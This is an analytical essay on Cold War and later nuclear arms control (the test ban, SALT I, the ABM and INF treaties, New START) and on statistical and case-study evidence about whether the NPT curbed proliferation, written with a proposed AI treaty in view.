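Only disarmament requires the total number of weapons to fall. A supporter of stability can welcome new submarines, and a supporter of advantage can back a treaty because of the weapons it permits. Maurer argues that successful agreements have served several purposes at once, because a president has to reach a deal at home as well as with the rival government. He shows this in detail for only one treaty, the 1972 agreement on missile defence, but the 1963 test ban also fits his argument.

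### The price of the 1963 test ban

Radioactive fallout led the nuclear powers to negotiate a test ban. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain set off 231 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents. One American test in 1954 was nearly twice as powerful as its designers expected and left dangerous fallout over about 5,000 square miles. The fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The three governments stopped testing in late 1958 while they discussed a permanent ban, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States followed two weeks later.

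The talks on a complete ban failed, largely over how many inspections the Soviet Union would allow. The three governments settled for a ban on tests in the air, under water and in space. In January 1959, when John McCone ran the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that built American warheads, he had proposed stopping tests in the air and continuing them underground. The secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, thought this politically impossible at the time.

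The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, could have defeated even the limited treaty by testifying against it. In April 1963 they argued that only "an energetic test program in all environments" could give the United States superiority in every area of nuclear weapons technology. The Office of the Historian's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara* records that by July they had conceded that a limited ban had the advantage of not needing inspections on Soviet soil, because it allowed underground tests. In August they supported the treaty, on condition that the government kept testing underground and improved its means of detecting foreign tests.

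President Kennedy put the conditions in writing in *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views* (1963), which gave the Senate eight "unqualified and unequivocal assurances". He promised to carry on underground testing "vigorously and diligently", to stay ready to resume tests in the air, to expand the detection network and to maintain strong weapons laboratories. Two weeks later the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Staying ready to resume tests alone required ships, aircraft and a dedicated staff, and cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion in total before Congress ended the programme in 1993.

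The government also had to satisfy its allies. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) describes the test ban as part of an unwritten settlement over Germany. Soviet leaders feared a West German bomb, and signing the treaty would make one much harder to develop. In return for West German restraint, the Soviet Union would leave West Berlin alone. West Germany wanted proof that the United States would still defend it, so McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, privately told Chancellor Adenauer that both countries should keep expanding their forces. McNamara told the Senate that the treaty might even increase American superiority, because the United States was better at underground testing.

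The official counts show the effect on testing. The American figures below come from the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015) and exclude joint tests with Britain. The Soviet figures come from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*.

| Period | US tests | US average per year | Soviet tests | Soviet average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1951–1958 | 188 | 24 | 82 | 10 |
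| 1959–1960 (testing pause) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961–1962 | 106 | 53 | 138 | 69 |
| 1963 (treaty signed) | 43 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| 1964–1970 | 314 | 45 | 110 | 16 |
| 1971–1990 | 356 | 18 | 384 | 19 |

In the seven years after the treaty, the United States tested almost twice as often as it had in the 1950s. The Soviet Union carried out more than twice as many tests after the treaty as before it. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped both countries develop weapons by making underground tests routine.

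The figures fit that conclusion but do not prove that the treaty raised the number of tests. In 1962, the last full year before the treaty, the nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, more than in any other year. Without a treaty they would probably have gone on testing in the air, which was cheaper. The treaty may have mattered more through its effect on public opinion. Anger about fallout had helped bring about a pause in testing of almost three years, and moving the explosions underground removed the main reason for it. Even the pause had restrained weapons designers less than it seemed to. According to a speech in the Senate's debate, *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the American laboratories increased their staffs during the pause.

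### The money pledged with New START

A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so in 2010 President Obama needed Republican support for New START. Several Republicans, led by Jon Kyl of Arizona, wanted more money for the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads. In May the administration planned to spend about $80 billion on these facilities over ten years, and in November it raised the figure to about $85 billion. It also planned to spend more than $100 billion on missiles, submarines and bombers. Kyl still voted against the treaty, but the Senate approved it in December by 71 votes to 26.

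The treaty probably brought some of the spending forward and made it easier for Democrats to support. The sum rose while senators were bargaining over it, which makes the pledge look like the price of their votes, but that last increase was only about $5 billion, and much of the rest would have been hard to avoid. The missiles and submarines dated mostly from the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s, and any government that meant to keep such weapons would eventually have had to replace them. In the years after the vote Congress, which was cutting spending generally, provided less than the plan called for, though the programme has outlasted the treaty.

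### What SALT I left uncounted

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced two agreements in May 1972, usually known as SALT I. One was the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which covered missile defences. The other was a five-year agreement that froze the number of launchers, meaning silos for land-based missiles and launch tubes on submarines. The United States kept its roughly 1,050 silos and the Soviet Union its roughly 1,620. If they dismantled older launchers, the United States could have up to 710 submarine tubes and the Soviet Union up to 950. Satellite images could be used to count the launchers, but not the warheads on each missile.

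The United States was already fitting each missile with several warheads that could hit different targets, known as multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs). The newest American land-based missile carried three, and a new submarine missile usually carried about ten. The number of warheads grew quickly under the freeze on launchers. By the American government's count, the United States had about 5,700 warheads on its long-range missiles and bombers in 1972 and about 9,200 in 1979. It estimated that the Soviet total rose from about 2,500 to about 5,000 over the same period.

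MIRVs also made a first strike look more practical. Suppose an attacker aims two warheads at each enemy silo, to be fairly sure of destroying it. Then 100 missiles can threaten 50 silos if each missile carries one warhead, and 500 silos if each carries ten. Thomas Schelling, who helped develop the theory of stability, complained in 1985 that arms control had "gone off the tracks" since the early 1970s. As Cameron recounts, Schelling thought governments argued over numbers of weapons while new technology undermined the stability the numbers were meant to protect.

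The United States first tested MIRVs in flight in 1968 and deployed them in 1970, two years before SALT I, so the agreement did not create them. They were originally meant to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, but deployment continued after the ABM Treaty restricted those defences to a token level. This suggests that the programme had support that depended on neither the treaty nor the threat that had first justified it. SALT I's freeze on missile numbers probably still made MIRVs more attractive, because countries could add warheads to the missiles they already had.

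The next generation of weapons was more closely linked to the treaty. Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, insisted on improvements to American forces, and the administration pressed on with a new land-based missile called the MX, the Trident submarine missile and the B-1 bomber. According to Cameron, it did so partly to win support for SALT I from conservatives and the Pentagon. But such promises did not guarantee that the weapons would be produced. President Carter cancelled the B-1 in 1977, five years after the agreement, and President Reagan revived it in 1981 for separate reasons.

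Some critics of arms control read the same period the opposite way. *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026), a study for the National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish American research group, argues that the United States restrained itself after 1972 while the Soviet Union took advantage and built up. The Soviet build-up was real, and it is good evidence against the idea that one side's restraint reliably produces restraint in the other. But the United States added about 3,500 warheads in seven years, which is hard to describe as restraint. Dodge also writes that the ABM Treaty prohibited American research on missile defence, but Maurer shows that it allowed research and some testing because the Pentagon had insisted on both.

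Later treaties had similar gaps. New START counted each bomber as one warhead, whatever it carried, although an American B-52 can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles. Eric Edelman, a former senior Pentagon official, points out in *Arms Control* (2021), written for the defence think tank CSBA, that this rule let both sides hold more warheads than the limit of 1,550 suggested, and that Russia took advantage of it.

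### Missile defence as a bargaining chip

President Johnson proposed limits on missile defence in the 1960s to avoid an expensive race. Nixon wanted to build a defence and, according to Cameron, wanted Congress to fund it so that he would have enough leverage to stop the growth of the Soviet missile force. In March 1969 his defence secretary, Melvin Laird, proposed a system called Safeguard, with 12 sites across the United States. Congress nearly refused to fund it. In August the Senate split 50–50 on the first sites, and Vice President Agnew broke the tie.

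The narrow vote changed the Pentagon's position. Laird and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American electronics would eventually produce a much better defence than the Soviet Union could build, but they now doubted that Congress would pay for one soon. They began to favour a strict treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to the level Congress would allow the United States. The State Department and the government's arms control agency wanted one too, because they considered missile defences dangerous whoever owned them. In April 1970 the United States proposed one or two sites for each side, and the Soviet Union accepted the principle immediately.

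That summer Congress seemed willing to pay for more sites after all, and Laird and Packard regretted the offer. They sought four American sites for every Soviet one, and later a system with thousands of interceptors that only the United States could have. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, concluded that the Soviet Union would accept only equality. The treaty allowed each country two sites, and the two governments later reduced the limit to one.

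Even so, the Pentagon got several things it wanted. The United States could operate a site, test components and research entirely new kinds of defence. Either side could also withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. A complete ban would have been easier to verify, but Laird and Packard accepted a greater risk of Soviet cheating so that the United States could keep testing. They expected the treaty to last until the United States had the technology and political support for a real defence, while their opponents in the State Department hoped it would be permanent. When President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw, supporters of stability felt betrayed. Maurer argues that the withdrawal also followed naturally from what the Pentagon had wanted from the treaty.

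Safeguard worked as a bargaining chip. Soviet negotiators cared most about limiting American defences, and they accepted the freeze on offensive launchers in return. The United States completed only one Safeguard site, in North Dakota, and closed it within months of its opening in 1975. The money spent on that site was part of the cost of the treaty, but without a treaty Laird would have kept asking Congress for a dozen sites.

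### Cruise missiles and the 1979 decision

Cruise missiles, which are small pilotless jets that fly low to avoid radar, were much harder to trade away. SALT I did not cover them. In 1973 Kissinger urged the Pentagon to keep an air-launched version going, partly to have something to offer in the next round of talks. The Air Force had shown little enthusiasm for it. But as guidance improved, the Pentagon came to value the missile, and American negotiators ended up defending it against Soviet demands for limits. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which never took effect, would have limited the number of bombers carrying such missiles but allowed the programme to continue. The first air-launched cruise missiles from the programme entered service in 1982.

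The technology for a long-range cruise missile was ready, so someone would probably have built one eventually. But the talks helped this programme survive when the service that would use the missile had doubts. By the time the Soviet Union was ready to bargain, the programme had factories, and its engineers and military planners did not want to lose it.

In the 1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach all of Western Europe. In December 1979 NATO, the Western military alliance, decided to place 572 American missiles in Europe, 464 ground-launched cruise missiles and 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles, while offering to negotiate limits on such weapons. Cameron quotes the State Department's view that West Germany needed "periodic reassurances" about American protection. American officials also thought that new missiles would cause less political trouble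 in Europe if they came with an offer of talks. The offer of arms control made the missiles easier to deploy, since several European governments would have struggled to accept them without it.

A treaty followed the decision, but only after several years of protests and new missiles. In 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its own missiles, and the Soviet Union refused. When the first American missiles arrived in late 1983, Soviet negotiators walked out. They returned in 1985, the year Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. In December 1987 he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 and the United States destroyed 846, most of which it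 had built after NATO made its decision.

Supporters of bargaining from strength treat this as their best case. Kennedy had made a similar argument in 1963, when he wrote in his message to the Senate on the test ban that the growing power of the American arsenal had helped persuade others to accept a limit. But when the missiles arrived in 1983, the Soviets walked out of the talks, and agreement came only after their leadership changed. Edelman, who supports a strong arsenal, attributes the treaty largely to political change inside the Soviet Union, which had made the contest over Europe less important. Gorbachev might have wanted an agreement in any case, but without the American missiles he would have had much less reason to give up more than twice as many of his own.

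The treaty lasted 32 years. It applied to only two countries, and China, Pakistan and others kept building missiles of the same range. Russian ministers complained about this from 2005. The United States and Russia invited other states to join in 2007, and none did. Edelman dates Russia's decision to develop missiles of the prohibited range to about 2008. Russia could legally put its Kalibr cruise missile on ships, but a ground-launched version would have broken the treaty. The United States spent more than five years trying to persuade Russia to comply, then left in August 2019.

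### Atoms for Peace and India's bomb

In their 1946 report, Oppenheimer and his fellow consultants warned that inspection would fail if each country ran its own dangerous nuclear plants. American policy went against this warning in December 1953, when President Eisenhower proposed in his Atoms for Peace speech that governments give uranium to an international agency, which would make it available for medicine, farming and electricity. In principle, uranium given to the agency could not be used in weapons. But the resulting agency, the IAEA, never became an important store of uranium, and concentrated instead on inspection and on promoting civilian nuclear technology.

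Under Atoms for Peace, the United States supplied research reactors, fuel and training to many countries. Meanwhile, its own stockpile grew from just over 1,000 warheads in 1953 to more than 18,000 in 1960 because Eisenhower relied on nuclear weapons for defence. Atoms for Peace did not cause this growth, but it gave the government something hopeful to say about nuclear technology during the buildup.

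The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar double task at home. Congress created it in 1946 to develop and build weapons, and in 1954 also made it responsible for promoting and regulating a civil nuclear industry. Its handling of fallout shows the trouble with combining these jobs. Burr and Montford report that it publicly denied that atmospheric tests harmed anyone's health while its own studies raised questions about contaminated food. A later government study tentatively estimated that fallout may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

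The Commission also hoped to use nuclear explosives for civil engineering. In June 1963 its chairman suggested digging a new Panama Canal with them. A White House adviser objected that this would take dozens or hundreds of explosions and would make a test ban meaningless. Kennedy's eighth assurance to the Senate nevertheless promised to continue the work, and the United States carried out 27 such tests between 1961 and 1973. Congress broke up the Commission in 1974 and created a separate body to regulate civil plants, partly because critics thought one agency could not both promote and regulate an industry.

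The NPT made promoting civil nuclear technology a treaty promise. It recognised a right to that technology for states that agreed to forgo the bomb and accept inspection, and promised them any benefits from peaceful nuclear explosions. The exchange was looser than people often suppose. Cameron cites the political scientist Dane Swango's finding that the United States was reluctant to give more help to countries that joined or to cut help to important countries that did not, such as Brazil. The nuclear-armed states promised only to pursue negotiations on disarmament. American and Soviet negotiators also left the wording loose enough for NATO to keep training allied crews to deliver American nuclear weapons in wartime.

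Civil nuclear assistance helped India carry out its first nuclear test, on 18 May 1974. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor in the 1950s, and the United States had supplied its heavy water. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but the agreement did not require international inspection. India called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion, an idea that the United States and the Soviet Union had done much to make respectable.

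This is strong evidence against how governments promoted nuclear technology in the 1950s, but weaker evidence against the NPT, because the reactor was older than the treaty and India never joined. The treaty had already partly addressed the problem by requiring inspection of nuclear exports to states without nuclear weapons, and after 1974 the main exporters formed a group to agree on stricter rules.

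India would probably have built a bomb eventually without Canadian help. It had capable scientists and a powerful motive, since China had tested a weapon in 1964. But India's own large research reactor, Dhruva, did not start up until 1985, which suggests that the gift of CIRUS may have saved it as much as a decade. We would need statistics, rather than one case, to judge whether civil aid has made other countries more likely to seek weapons.

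### The case for paying the price

Cameron defends the bargains by arguing that new American weapons reassured allies that the United States would still fight for them, which gave those allies less reason to build bombs of their own. Schelling admired the agreements but considered the weapons dangerous, whereas in Cameron's view the weapons helped to hold the agreements together. Officials at the time thought as Cameron does. Nixon told his advisers that "to our allies and the public, appearances matter", and McNamara had named West Germany, Japan, Australia and Sweden among the countries that might soon acquire nuclear weapons.

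The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is mainly the fears of American officials, and those who wanted new weapons had a reason to stress how nervous the allies were. West Germany also had to weigh the likely Soviet reaction to a German bomb, its dependence on American troops and divided opinion at home, none of which required the United States to have more accurate missiles.

The limits themselves give defenders a stronger argument. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in the air in 1963 and did not start again, although France and China carried on for years. The ABM Treaty restricted missile defences for 30 years, and the INF Treaty removed a whole class of missile from Europe for almost as long. START I limited each side to 6,000 long-range warheads under its counting rules, and New START reduced the limit to 1,550 under different ones. Edelman compares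 the 1,700 to 2,200 warheads allowed by the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty of 2002 with Cold War peaks of 36,000 and 40,000. This exaggerates the treaties' effect, because the peaks include short-range and stored weapons and the limit does not, but a like-for-like comparison still shows a large cut.

Edelman nevertheless doubts that arms control deserves much of the credit. He writes that the process often "ratified or provided a rationale for programs" that officials wanted for other reasons, and he attributes the deep cuts mainly to the end of the rivalry. Keith Payne's foreword to Dodge's study cites the strategist Colin Gray for a similar view, that arms control follows peace.

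The treaties deserve less blame for new weapons, and less credit for cuts, if these would have happened anyway. MIRVs and the recent American modernisation would very probably have gone ahead without any agreement. It is less clear whether the cuts would have. The end of the Cold War gave both governments a reason to reduce their forces, but START I set how far the reductions would go and let each government check what the other was doing.

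The aftermath of the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty also counts against the idea that treaties merely follow events. Dodge notes that the 2002 treaty, which cut long-range warheads further, followed the withdrawal, contrary to predictions of a new arms race. However, Russia's parliament had approved START II on the condition that the ABM Treaty survive, and the day after the withdrawal took effect in June 2002, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II. START II would have abolished land-based missiles with several warheads, which SALT I had left uncounted. Russia and the United States remained free to deploy them, and Russia still does.

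## Statistical studies of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The arms control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union are too few to study statistically. The NPT is easier to study this way because countries joined it at different times between 1968 and the late 1990s, and a few never joined. Political scientists can therefore compare members with non-members to see whether membership made a government less likely to seek nuclear weapons. The answer matters to people who propose a similar treaty for AI, because the NPT is a useful precedent only if it held back governments that wanted the bomb, rather than mostly being signed by governments with no interest in it.

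### Why members and non-members differ

Governments chose whether to join the treaty, and those with the least to give up tended to join first. Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar studied when countries joined between 1968 and 2000. According to *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint* (Potter 2010), they found that countries signed fairly quickly if they had little to fear from their neighbours or would have struggled to build a bomb, while countries that gave up more by renouncing the bomb took longer. In *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, Fuhrmann and Li found a similar pattern among the 109 countries eligible to join regional treaties against nuclear weapons. Those with military conflicts or nuclear resources were less likely to ratify.

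The same selection effect distorts the count of nuclear-armed states. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, Daniel Bressler's essay for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes it in more detail. Some members of the treaty never wanted nuclear weapons. Others may have wanted them but joined under pressure from allies, then found that inspections and the threat of punishment made a bomb impractical. A government might also inherit the treaty from a predecessor less interested in nuclear weapons, and stay in because expelling the inspectors would reveal its plans. Membership records don't distinguish these cases, and a government that wants a bomb has a strong incentive to hide that it does.

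An invented example shows how misleading a simple comparison of treaty members and non-members can be. Suppose that 30 of 100 countries are tempted by nuclear weapons and 70 are not. Outside the treaty, a tempted country has a 50 per cent chance of starting a weapons programme within a decade, and an untempted country never starts one. Fifty of the 100 countries join the treaty. The table compares an ineffective treaty that attracts mostly untempted countries with an effective treaty that great powers press tempted countries to join.

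| | Useless treaty | Effective treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a tempted member starts a programme | 50% | 25% |
| Members | 46 untempted, 4 tempted | 30 untempted, 20 tempted |
| Programmes among members | 2 (4%) | 5 (10%) |
| Non-members | 24 untempted, 26 tempted | 40 untempted, 10 tempted |
| Programmes among non-members | 13 (26%) | 5 (10%) |

Comparing all members with all non-members makes the useless treaty appear to cut the risk by about 85 per cent and the effective treaty appear to do nothing. Comparing only the tempted countries gives the right answers. Half of them start programmes whether or not they join the useless treaty, while the effective treaty cuts the rate from half to a quarter. But researchers can make this comparison only if they know which countries are tempted.

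Even then, comparing members with non-members fails if the treaty also restrains countries that stay out, for example because suppliers tighten their exports to everyone. A treaty that halved the risk of proliferation in every tempted country would leave both groups with the same rate, and a researcher would find no effect.

### Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to compare similar countries in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), which Bressler considers the most advanced attempt so far. Their data covered 1970 to 2000, with one observation per country per year. They first used the other international treaties each country had joined to estimate how willing it was to commit to treaties in general. They then used this estimate and other information to calculate how likely the country was to ratify the NPT.

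They then matched country-years that were similar on these measures but differed in NPT membership. For each, they recorded whether the country was pursuing nuclear weapons that year and whether it acquired them. The estimated probability of pursuit in a given year was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members.

This is a large effect, and the method deals with an important part of the selection problem. However, willingness to sign treaties is an imperfect guide to whether a government wants a bomb. Iraq and Libya both joined the NPT and then sought nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge that their model cannot include everything that affects a government's wishes, but their tests found that a missing factor would have to be quite strong to reverse their result. A secret decision not to build a bomb, made before a government signed, might be such a factor. The evidence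 is also weaker than the number of observations suggests, because the same few countries account for most of the years in which anyone was seeking a bomb.

### Thirteen studies with mixed results

Fuhrmann and Lupu compared 13 quantitative studies of the treaty. Six found that membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. If countries uninterested in nuclear weapons were the most likely to join, studies that ignored this should have overstated the treaty's effect. Such selection therefore cannot explain why so many studies found little effect. The treaty may have had little effect, or its effect may be hidden because great powers pressured enough countries that were tempted by nuclear weapons to join. There may also be too few cases to measure the effect.

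The studies also addressed different questions. According to Potter, Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke found that members were only slightly less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, and thought that the spread of technology under the treaty offset its restraining effect. Philipp Bleek found that signing the treaty did not affect whether a country started a weapons programme, but that members with programmes were less likely to finish them. This can be reconciled with Fuhrmann and Lupu's result, because a country that gives up its programme early spends fewer years pursuing weapons, even if the treaty did nothing to stop it from starting.

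More recently, Kaplow's *Signing Away the Bomb* concluded from several statistical tests that the NPT had slowed proliferation. It also found that the treaty had helped countries acquire nuclear latency, the ability to build a bomb fairly quickly if they decide to.

Bressler doubts that statistics can settle what effect the treaty has had. Few countries have sought nuclear weapons, and governments hide when their programmes begin and end, so reclassifying a handful of events can change a study's result. The deeper problem, which better data would not remove, is that countries were not assigned to the treaty at random. He suggests that the treaty's effect may be what two econometricians call a "fundamentally unidentified question", one that the available data can't answer.

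Near-universal membership makes it hard to extend the studies beyond 2000. Only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined, and North Korea has left. Each additional year of data covers about 190 members and very few non-members to compare them with.

Comparing periods instead of countries doesn't help much in measuring the treaty's effect. Six countries, counting Israel, acquired nuclear weapons in the 25 years before the treaty took effect, and four have built them in the 56 years since. But the countries most able and eager to build a bomb probably went first, so the pace might have slowed without the treaty. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who studies leaders' motives, thinks few leaders have ever wanted the bomb. He argues that there would have been far more proliferation before the NPT if the treaty had been the main restraint. Potter replies that Hymans and others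 who play down the treaty rely on a small number of countries.

### The threat of American sanctions

The United States gave governments another reason not to seek nuclear weapons in the mid-1970s, when Congress passed laws that cut off aid to countries that took certain steps towards a bomb. Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, argues that these laws kept some countries from starting weapons programmes.

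Governments that expect sanctions and would be badly hurt by them are unlikely to start a nuclear weapons programme. Those that start anyway have usually decided that they want the bomb enough to endure sanctions. This helps explain why sanctions stopped only three of the 22 programmes already under way when the sanctions began, a figure Fuhrmann gives in the roundtable by Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) on Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb*. Fuhrmann compares sanctions to speeding fines, which we can't judge without also counting the drivers who never speed.

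*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) therefore looks at which countries started programmes at all. In Miller's theory, the threat works only if the government believes it and depends heavily on the United States for trade, aid or protection. If so, dependence on the United States should have made a bigger difference after the new laws than before. His statistics fit this prediction, and the pattern remains when he accounts for NPT membership.

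Imposed sanctions can still succeed if they surprise the government they target. It may have started its programme before the threat was credible, or it may have expected sanctions only from the United States and then faced them from many countries at once.

Fuhrmann points out that a model cannot easily separate the effect of the sanctions from the effects of the treaty and of export controls, because the changes overlap so much in time. Miller compares the years before and after 1976, but the NPT took effect in 1970, and the main exporters of nuclear technology agreed on common controls in the years after India's 1974 test. Fuhrmann also suggests that the treaty made sanctions easier to justify, because it specified what governments had promised not to do. If so, some of the effect that Miller attributes to American law is due to the treaty.

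### Superpower collusion

Another explanation, developed in Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), is that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to stop other countries from getting the bomb. If one superpower let its allies have nuclear weapons, the other would do the same. Neither would gain much on the other, and both would lose influence over allies that could defend themselves. The superpowers had already seen this with France and China, which became much harder to manage as they developed their own bombs. Both superpowers therefore did better by opposing the spread of nuclear weapons to allies and enemies alike.

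Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers could not have coerced every country, and could enforce the NPT only because most complied voluntarily, in return for civil nuclear technology and the assurance that their neighbours would stay non-nuclear too. This let the superpowers concentrate on the few that held out. Coe and Vaynman support this with the history of the NPT negotiations and with data on how the superpowers reacted when countries failed to join or comply. They conclude that the treaty and its enforcement together substantially reduced proliferation.

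Some of the best evidence for the argument is in Miller's own book. Coe points out in Saunders and colleagues' roundtable that President Kennedy worried Israel's reactor might lead Egypt to ask the Soviet Union for help with a bomb. A committee advising President Johnson after China's first nuclear test recognised that the United States needed Soviet help to stop proliferation.

The motives were probably more mixed than the theory suggests. In an *H-Diplo* review forum (Maddux, Macdonald et al. 2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti gives more weight to Soviet fear of a West German bomb. He also argues that both superpowers put their wider rivalry first when it conflicted with nonproliferation.

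The NPT also survived the end of the Cold War. Bressler observes in CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* that France, China, Argentina and Brazil all joined after the Berlin Wall fell. Superpower collusion therefore can't be the only thing sustaining the treaty, though it could still have been essential at the start, before other governments had got used to the arrangement.

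### Civil and military nuclear aid

India's use of a Canadian reactor to make plutonium raised the question of whether civil nuclear aid leads to weapons in other countries too. Fuhrmann investigated this in 2009 with data on more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received this help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to complete them, especially if they also faced security threats. He argues that civil help gives a country trained people and equipment, which make a later weapons programme cheaper.

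In a study published the same year, Matthew Kroenig found that countries were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they had received what he called sensitive assistance, which includes help with designing a bomb, supplies of weapons-grade material, and plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. France gave Israel this kind of help, and China gave it to Pakistan.

These studies also have a selection problem. A government that wants a bomb has an extra reason to ask for nuclear technology, so the raw association probably exaggerates how much the aid itself contributed. But Kroenig's result is easy to believe, since producing the nuclear material is one of the hardest parts of building a bomb.

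The NPT promises its members civil nuclear technology, but countries were sharing that technology before the treaty existed. *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (Colgan and Miller, 2019) traces the practice to the 1950s, when each superpower began helping its allies. The superpowers soon cooperated to create the IAEA and put safeguards on this assistance. The treaty may have made the trade safer by requiring inspections, while also giving more countries the skills to build a bomb.

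### How particular countries stopped, or did not

Case histories can check the statistics, because they show what governments wanted before they signed and what changed their minds.

South Korea and Taiwan fit Miller's argument well. South Korea began its programme in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing some of its troops, and arranged to buy a plutonium extraction plant from France. American officials threatened to withhold finance for a power reactor and to reconsider the whole alliance. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and cancelled the plant the following year.

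Taiwan had ratified the treaty in 1970 but still worked towards a bomb. Under American pressure, it promised in the 1970s to stop, but it later resumed the work in secret. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA fled to the United States, and Washington made Taiwan close the reactor that could have supplied its plutonium. Neither government could easily have defended itself without American help. Both had started before American law made the threat of sanctions credible, which may explain why they took the risk. The treaty gave American officials a promise to point to, but the programmes ended mainly because of American leverage.

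Sweden is a better example of restraint without coercion. It had the scientists, the uranium and an active research programme, and in 1957 American intelligence expected it to produce its first weapons in about 1961. But the governing Social Democrats disagreed about the bomb and kept postponing a decision, while military leaders came to see that building it would take money from aircraft and other conventional forces. Swedish leaders also expected some American protection if the Soviet Union attacked. Sweden had effectively given up on nuclear weapons by the time it signed the NPT in 1968. In a statistical study, it counts as a member that did not seek weapons, although the treaty was not the reason.

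South Africa also decided to disarm before it joined the NPT. It built six bombs despite American sanctions, then dismantled them and joined in 1991. It disarmed partly because President de Klerk wanted to end the country's isolation, and partly because Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Soviet threat was fading.

Israel destroyed reactors in two treaty members, Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. The 1981 attack delayed Iraq's programme but did not end it. Iraq then put far more effort into secret work, which inspectors missed even though some of it took place next to sites they visited. Experts later judged that Iraq might have been less than a year from a bomb when the Gulf War interrupted the programme in 1991. The coalition fought that war to free Kuwait, so the programme's end was partly luck. After the war, inspectors found and dismantled much of what remained. Inspectors had also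 largely missed Syria's reactor, which Syria is not known to have rebuilt.

Outside pressure did not stop India, Israel or Pakistan from building nuclear weapons. American sanctions on Pakistan failed in the late 1970s, and after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help. According to Maddux and Macdonald's forum, President Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said "we will now set that aside for the time being". Once Israel, Pakistan and South Africa had made progress towards a bomb, American officials tried to persuade them to keep their work hidden and avoid tests. This policy did not prevent proliferation, but it may have given neighbouring governments less reason to seek their own weapons.

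Neither sanctions nor negotiations stopped North Korea, which had joined the treaty in 1985, from building nuclear weapons. The United States was reluctant to use force because North Korea could have retaliated against Seoul with conventional artillery.

The cases fit Bleek's result better than the idea that membership stops governments from wanting a bomb. South Korea, Taiwan, Iraq and Syria were all members for at least part of the time they sought one. But the countries that built bombs after 1970 did so outside the treaty or, in North Korea's case, tested one only after leaving. Bressler notes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. This may be because the treaty hindered its members, or because the most determined governments stayed out.

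### What the treaty added to power

The treaty cannot enforce itself. The United States, often with Soviet help, put most of the pressure on governments that wanted the bomb. But it is hard to put pressure on a secret programme, and inspections provide information that other governments can act on.

Peh and Park (2026), in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, argue that the NPT worked in this limited sense even in North Korea. Inspectors gathered credible evidence that the country had broken its commitments. This gave the United Nations grounds to act and led to a 1994 agreement with the United States, under which North Korea froze its plutonium production for about eight years. Detection gave diplomats time, a benefit that counting nuclear-armed states would miss, but the diplomacy failed. Peh and Park end their analysis at North Korea's withdrawal from the treaty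 in 2003, three years before its first nuclear test.

The treaty also reduced the number of countries that needed pressure. A government with no great wish for a bomb might still build one if it expected its neighbours to, and the treaty gave it some assurance that they would not. Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* models a division of labour in which a general treaty is enough for most countries, while the superpowers use individual threats and rewards for those that would give up more by complying. Statistical studies may miss much of the treaty's benefit, because a country can feel safer when its neighbours join, whether or not it joins.

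However, violators were not punished consistently. Kaplow's chapter *Enforcement* found that they were less likely to face severe punishment if they belonged to more of the agreements connected with the treaty. He thinks enforcers treat membership as a sign of a government's true intentions. That may be sensible, but it also means that a government can get some leniency by signing more of these agreements.

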